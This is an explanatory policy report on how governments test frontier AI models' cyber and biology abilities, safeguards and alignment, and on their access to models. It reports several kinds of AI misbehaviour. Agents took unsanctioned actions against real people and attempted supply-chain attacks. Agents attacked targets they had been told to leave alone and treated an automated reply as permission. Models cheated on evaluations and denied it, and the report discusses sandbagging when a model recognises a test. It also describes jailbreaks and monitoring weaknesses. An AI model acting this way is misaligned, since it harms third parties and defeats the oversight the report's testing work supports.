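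Scores on several sets of tasks, including the cyber ones, kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score across a range of budgets, from what almost anyone could use to what a well-funded attacker could.

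A fixed token budget makes it easier to compare old models with new ones. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates how quickly AI's cyber abilities are growing, although it knows this understates what the newest models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the calculation no longer works.

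The calculation also needs a comparison with people, so AISI defines each task's length as the time a human expert would take to do it. It can then say, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A minister can understand that more easily than a raw score. But AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. AI also struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, so a model with a 16-minute result can't do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes.

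### Three successes in ten

In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It finished three, and was the first model to finish any. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts. That version also finished three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

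Testers repeat the task because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They want to know the true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed over thousands of runs, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. If the true rate were 6.7%, the chance of no successes in ten attempts would be about 50%, of one success 36%, and of two 11.5%, which leaves 2.5% for three or more. A true rate below about 7% would therefore make AISI's result very surprising. If the true rate were 65%, the chance of three or fewer successes would also be 2.5%. The interval for three out of ten therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. The same method gives the other intervals in the table, which includes results from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built later.

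| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
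| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. These results alone don't establish that the newer version was twice as good, or even that it was better, though the result on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think it was better.

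An official can safely conclude that Mythos Preview can take over this network, because one genuine success is enough to show that. The exact success rate matters less for many decisions, since an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 30% chance. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, and AISI's ranges have no penalty for setting off alarms.

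Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. The intervals also reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts on the same simulated network, so an official can't use them to judge how the model would do on a different one.

### Zero Energy

AISI published its results for Zero Energy on 1 December 2026, the day after Burnham's statement to MPs. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The designers had planted a chain of weaknesses in The Last Ones for the model to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to discover a route that AISI didn't know about.

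Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated technical fault cut short one run by GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

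Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gives the median time, but a minister who read only the headline would think a typical attack took a third as long as it did.

The test differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the results don't reflect what the public versions would do, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was small and had no cloud services or real users, and AISI turned off one of its standard protections because of a technical conflict. AISI had also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access than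 intended, although they still had no login details.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That is reasonable for what the model can do in this simulation, because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved the results. But the findings don't set a minimum for the danger to a real company, because the misconfiguration and the missing defenders made the task easier. AISI plans to strengthen the network and test models starting from both outside and inside it.

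Ministers also need someone to explain what a result means for the country. The NCSC did this for Zero Energy on the day AISI published. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or get past a capable security team. But according to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

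Haigh also used AISI's work to estimate how long organisations have to prepare. AISI had found that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by four to six months, so he expected that anyone would be able to download a model comparable to Astra during 2027. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Most of his practical advice, such as fixing known weaknesses within hours, applies whether the attacker is a person or a machine, so a government can act on it without knowing the models' exact success rate.

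### A trial with people

A cyber range suits a model that can carry out an attack by itself. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so officials need to know how much a model helps that person. The most direct way to find out is to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known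 genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had goals but no instructions. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The trial's main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because there were so few successes, the 95% interval for AI's effect is wide. It runs from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, to AI multiplying that rate by 2.6.

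Other results hint at a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, although chance could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Counting such steps can reveal help that counting only finished projects would miss.

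The models had beaten experts on written biology tests, so the small effect surprised many people. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. The effect may have been small partly because novices can't recognise a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect materials for one of the tasks, and participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading about it.

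The trial gives officials good evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for beginners. It doesn't settle whether companies were right to add extra protections in 2025, because access could still have as much as doubled the success rate, or even more. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who may be better at judging a model's answers.

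The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only its last two weeks. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. AISI can run a new model on an old range within days, but repeating the biology trial requires new participants and another eight weeks in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

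Governments have to choose between fast tests of a model alone and slow trials of what people do with it. They could reduce the delay by funding trials in advance and having laboratories and staff ready when a new model comes out. Even then, it would make sense to use each trial mainly to check how well the fast tests predict what happens in a laboratory, because the next model will probably come out before the trial's results do.

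### How tests go wrong

Cyber ranges also go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but one did the first time AISI used the range. The newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed the six longest tasks in AISI's smaller suite on every attempt. Once the best models get full marks, a test can no longer show which is better or how quickly they are improving. AISI is now building ranges with active defenders, which should be harder and more realistic.

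Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tried to keep it from learning where it was. According to AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". A failed capability test is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, though a success still shows that the model has it. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of alignment, because a model might behave well only because it knows it is being tested.

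Successes also need checking, because if a model gets the answer through a flaw in the test, its score may overstate the ability the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did as well as the score. Reading the record takes much longer, since a single run on Zero Energy can use more than 70 million tokens.

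Testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. The institute tightened its security and ran Zero Energy without internet access. That was sensible, but it made the test less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet. More realistic tests allow a model to do more damage if it gets out.

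### Why capability tests are ahead of safety tests

Despite these problems, governments are much better at measuring what a model can do than whether a safeguard works. One reason is that a single success can prove that a model has an ability, whereas a safeguard that has stopped every attack so far may still fail when an attacker tries something new.

Testers can also use the same capability test on many models, whereas safety measures differ from company to company and a developer can change them after the test. AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between its release on 16 July 2026 and the planned publication of its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the best models at cyber tasks. Developers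 also have a commercial reason to measure ability, since the skills that worry security officials overlap with those that customers pay for.

AISI encountered this difference when it tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. It could count how many times the model finished The Last Ones. In six hours, its testers also developed a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

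## How does a government tell whether a safety measure works?

AISI's testers found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, which proved that the safeguards could fail. If they had found nothing, they would have learned only that their team could not do it in that time. An official therefore has to decide how many tests without a failure are enough to accept that a safety measure works.

### What a clean record is worth

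If a safety measure fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be very surprising, so testers can reasonably rule out that failure rate. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

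If a safety measure passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
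| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Testers can put 3,000 questions to a chatbot cheaply, but testing agents that work for hours costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and 3 million runs about $500 million.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which isn't true when an attacker searches for requests that work. If a safeguard fails on one harmful request in every 100,000, testers who try 300 at random have a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker whose software tries 500,000 variations has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then share that request, and the safeguard will fail every time anyone uses it.

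Attackers can also combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. In July 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two flaws and at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with a different kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. If the testers had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have written a reassuring report.

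### Safeguards against misuse

A failure rate means little when an attacker is determined, so testers report how much effort they needed to get past the safeguards. That figure is useful only if the developer has first said what the safeguards are meant to do.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers begin by stating a requirement, including which attackers they have in mind. For example, a developer whose policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks has to turn it into a claim that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer then lists its safeguards, which may stop users from getting harmful answers, keep dangerous users out, or keep the protection working as attackers learn. Next it gathers evidence, such as red-teaming results, and brings in outsiders to collect or assess some of it. It plans regular retesting,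 because people keep finding new ways round old defences. Finally it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why.

A reviewer can use these steps to see what a developer has left out. But the developer chooses the requirement, and can choose one that is vague or easy to meet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires that safeguards "robustly prevent" malicious people from using GPT-6 Astra to attack hardened targets or to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems. This requirement specifies the people and the harm, but "robustly" does not give testers a threshold for passing.

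AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the best public figures on how much effort it takes to get past a system's safeguards. AISI's testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that work across many kinds of harmful request, in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took ten minutes of expert time, because the testers could use a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. Both systems ended up answering questions about biological misuse that the companies had trained them to refuse.

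The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" and described "huge strides", though it also said that every system remained vulnerable. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. AISI found that basic, widely available methods worked against other recent systems, and that the same system's safeguards could be much easier to bypass on other subjects. Seven hours is also about one working day for a specialist, which would hardly slow a foreign intelligence service, although AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

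Officials also cannot assume that safeguards improve as models become more capable. In AISI's analysis of results from a public competition, differences in systems' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

Figures for expert effort also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers can automate the search, the hours a human expert needs become a poor measure of how hard an attack is.

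Models with published weights are even harder to protect, because users can easily undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. One possible remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for biological models that deal with proteins and did little damage to their other abilities, but the protection did not necessarily last after further training.

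Safeguards that experts can defeat may still be worth having. AISI argues that they can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. A government could therefore judge a safeguard by how many months of delay it provides and what defenders plan to do in that time.

### What agents do unasked

An alignment test looks for harmful things a model does without being asked. The clearest evidence so far came partly by accident, from a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026 to compare a new simulated network with an old one. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an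 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed the behaviour once in 35 runs. The other five models never showed it in a combined 44 runs. If those runs were split about equally, each model had only about nine, and finding no cases in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of more than a quarter.

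Even the figure for Mythos 5 is less certain than it appears. If the 43 runs had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 10% to 36%. But they were not, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

The design of the test also contributed. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but OpenAI points out that they did not specify how agents were allowed to use the internet. These mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, since some agents went too far even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. An official can safely conclude that Mythos 5 can behave this way unprompted, but not that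 it would do so in a fifth of ordinary jobs.

AISI later tested for similar behaviour in a simulation that could not affect live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Even when AISI explicitly told Astra to touch only certain local systems, it occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

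Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The habit of asking is encouraging if a person will be there to say no, but less so in the long, unattended jobs that companies want agents to do.

### When the model knows it is a test

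AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, but it is unclear which way this would change the figures. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it expects testers to be watching, or worse because it has worked out that nobody can get hurt. The July incident involved real people, but AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

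More testing does not solve this problem. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a tenth of the cases it takes to be real. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of runs. Many thousands of runs would make that estimate precise, but the rate in real use would be 10%.

Testers can check what a model writes as it works for signs that it knows it is being tested. AISI used software to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for models planning to do badly on purpose. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. If the software would have caught every case, the rule of three puts the true rate of such planning below about one in 900, but AISI warns that the software might have missed some.

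Asking a model whether it cheated on a test is also not enough. In AISI's cyber evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When testers questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit it.

Two competent tests can rank the same models in opposite order. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its deployed safeguards, did so at a rate of 48.2%, and Astra at 0.0%. Astra looks far safer than Sol on that test, but in AISI's simulation Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving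 the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the accompanying system card described them.

Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different incentives to misbehave. A developer that knows how its last model failed can work on that failure, and a test modelled on the same failure will then show a large improvement. The test is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to clarify how this test related to the model's training. The company also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

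Some critics think such tests cannot support any general claim about alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is much less likely than Sol to do destructive things in realistic browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, dismisses drawing broad conclusions about alignment from scores on mundane tasks. The objection is right about loss of control, which would happen in circumstances quite unlike office work. But the tests can support the narrower claim that Astra will lose fewer of its users' files, which matters to those users.

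AISI builds tests from past incidents, so its approach, like OpenAI's, can miss new kinds of failure. AISI acknowledged this in Help Net Security, calling the detection of such failures an "urgent and open technical question".

### Monitoring and company procedures

If nobody can show that a model will always act safely, a company can monitor it and intervene when it doesn't. Testers can measure monitoring more directly than alignment, by planting harmful actions among harmless ones and counting how many the monitor catches. They also need to count false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 actions in a million are harmful, it will catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to read more than a hundred alerts to find each real problem, and if they can't keep up, catching 95% of harmful actions will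 do little good.

AISI's experience in July shows why the speed of a monitor matters too. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing some. A government could accurately report the response time as about an hour, counting from detection, or as three days, counting from when the behaviour began.

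Monitors often rely on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. But a model can act on something it never wrote down, and OpenAI itself stresses the need for methods beyond reading the chain of thought. By July 2026, AISI had begun red-teaming the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Without such cooperation, a government can't verify a company's claim that it has a monitor.

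Written procedures are easier to examine. Anyone can read OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and see, without access to the company's systems, that its processes cover released models but cover internally used models only in some cases. This gap is significant because companies now use their strongest models for a long time before releasing them.

It is much harder to see whether a company follows its procedures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, tightening the controls on its research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training. An outsider could confirm that OpenAI had made the announcement and, later, that it had published new rules. But tighter controls leave no outward sign unless they fail, and a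 pause looks the same from outside as a training run that is behind schedule.

### What experts believe about the measures

When officials lack measurements, they can ask specialists for their opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, bias, and chemical, biological or nuclear harm.

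| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |

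Most of the highly rated measures gather information. An audit makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result, and an incident report can be written only after an incident has happened. Filtering acts directly on the model's answers, but the share of experts who agreed on it ranged from about half for one risk to more than four-fifths for another. The experts may have been right to prefer measures that gather information, since a government that has this information can drop measures that fail.

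But these are opinions, and Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. In practice, measures often fail because one of these conditions isn't met. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, and half of the study's authors were at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. The answers also date from 2024, before agents had broken out of any company's tests. Uuk and colleagues call for evidence of what the measures achieve in practice.

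In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, still found limited evidence that companies' risk management works. It also reported that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because more models exploited loopholes in the tests. In July the Singapore Consensus said that developers were distributing models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people could consistently get round.

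Safety measures are easier to evaluate for some harms, such as AI-generated child abuse images, because testers know what a failure looks like and there are enough cases to count. Bengio and colleagues describe the science of preventing these images as comparatively mature, and say that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common methods. Developers can filter such images out of training data, and software can check a model's output for them.

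### Putting the evidence together

Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil use a safety case to turn test results, monitoring drills and written procedures into a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes a claim, explains why it should be true and supplies evidence for each step. A reviewer then looks for any step that doesn't hold.

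*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer might use to show that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model cannot do a given harm, which a government can check with capability tests. Once a model succeeds at the harmful tasks in those tests, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest range, the developer can no longer use that argument. It must instead argue either that its safeguards will control the model or that the model can be trusted to behave well even though it could do harm. Developers therefore depend on safeguards and alignment, for which the evidence is weakest, once their models become dangerous.

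Suppose a developer argues that public access to its model will not help people without hacking skills break into a hospital's network. The developer admits that the model could help them if it had no safeguards, so the argument depends on the safeguards.

| Step in the argument | Developer's evidence | Reviewer's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses requests for this kind of help | It refused all 3,000 test requests | Did anyone write those requests to get past the safeguards, or are they what an ordinary user would type? |
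| Getting round the refusals takes more skill than these people have | Hired experts needed 40 hours | Once one expert has done it, how long does the next person need? |
| The company will notice a way round and close it before many people use it | In a drill, staff closed one within two days | Did the staff know what to look for? |

The refusals put the failure rate for ordinary requests below about 0.1%, which is useful but doesn't measure resistance to attackers. The 40 hours are the time the first person needs to find a way through. If that person publishes the method, a novice can copy it in a few minutes, so the second step depends entirely on the third. The third rests on a single drill, which used a weakness the company had chosen itself. The case therefore fails at the third step, because nobody has shown that the company would notice a method it had never seen.

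A developer could repair this case by paying outsiders to find new methods and recording how long its staff take to detect each one. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025 with Redwood Research and others, outlines a fuller version of that approach. In it, an imaginary developer measures how much effort attackers need to get past its safeguards, then uses the result to model how many would give up and how much harm the rest might do. After release it keeps testing, for example by rewarding people who report ways around the safeguards. If the estimated risk rises above a limit set beforehand, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. This gives officials something definite to check, but the estimate depends on how many people would try and how easily they would give up, which red-teaming can't measure.

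In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs. *Safety case template for frontier AI* had suggested in 2024 that cases for more capable systems could inform decisions to start or continue training. Requiring a case this early makes sense because a model can do harm during training and testing, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. But before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to argue from earlier ones. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in November that they had no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable models. An honest safety case might therefore cover only the first part of a run, with a commitment to stop and test the model before continuing.

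A more general objection is that a safety case can be persuasive and wrong. The people who write it usually want the project to go ahead, and a clear argument with a reference for every step can make a weak case look complete. This has happened even with aircraft, which are much better understood than AI. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for over thirty years.

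Supporters of safety cases can answer that the written argument allowed the review to identify the faults so precisely. That is an advantage over unconnected test results, but it helps only if a critical reader finds the faults before the accident. The Ministry had hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser on the Nimrod case, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for approving work it had not properly checked.

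## Do governments have the access, staff and independence to check?

To check AI better than QinetiQ checked the Nimrod, a government needs testers who can examine the model, know what to look for, and can report a bad result without losing their access or their jobs.

### Getting hold of the model

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI relies on companies' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. The institute also does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, so it cannot stop a release.

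For a short time in September 2026, AISI could not rely on getting access to new American models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, and that AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

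Neither company answered Kelly's questions before he published. Reuters got no immediate reply from them in October either, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Politico, says the companies did not object to the request. It is less clear whether the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, but the quoted part of AISI's letter contains no reason, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

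The White House reversed its position after 17 days, following lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked about access, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By then the models launched on 22 September had been out for almost three weeks, so if AISI had not seen them earlier, its tests came too late to influence their release.

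A British law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require companies to submit a frontier model before selling it in Britain, but a company could then release the model late there or not at all, and Parliament has no authority over the White House. The government has not proposed such a law. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said that Narayan's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In November Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street.

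The American centre, CAISI, also depends on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), these were not legally binding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that promised a voluntary process for companies to share models 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

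In practice the US government went further. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, after the administration asked it to restrict the launch. A White House official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But the administration had sent Anthropic an export-control directive two weeks before its request to OpenAI, so a company had good reason to cooperate. This gives the United States more reliable access than Britain has, but companies do not know what would count as a bad result, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike. The review covers only "closed" models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release.

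Of the three bodies, only the European Commission's AI Office has a legal right to examine a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and to fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

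An information request is the natural first step under these rules, because it takes the Office little effort and can justify a test later. Its usefulness depends on whether officials know what to ask for. A request for "all safety evaluations" could bring in thousands of pages, and a company could answer a narrower question truthfully without mentioning the result that matters. The Office has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well it uses them.

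### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these arrangements take effect when a company prepares to release a model, usually after using it internally for some time. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If Trump's 30-day notice had applied to that model, the government would have received it only after nearly two weeks of internal use.

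A model can do harm in that time, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. It can also help build its successor without ever going on sale, which worried AISI's directors.

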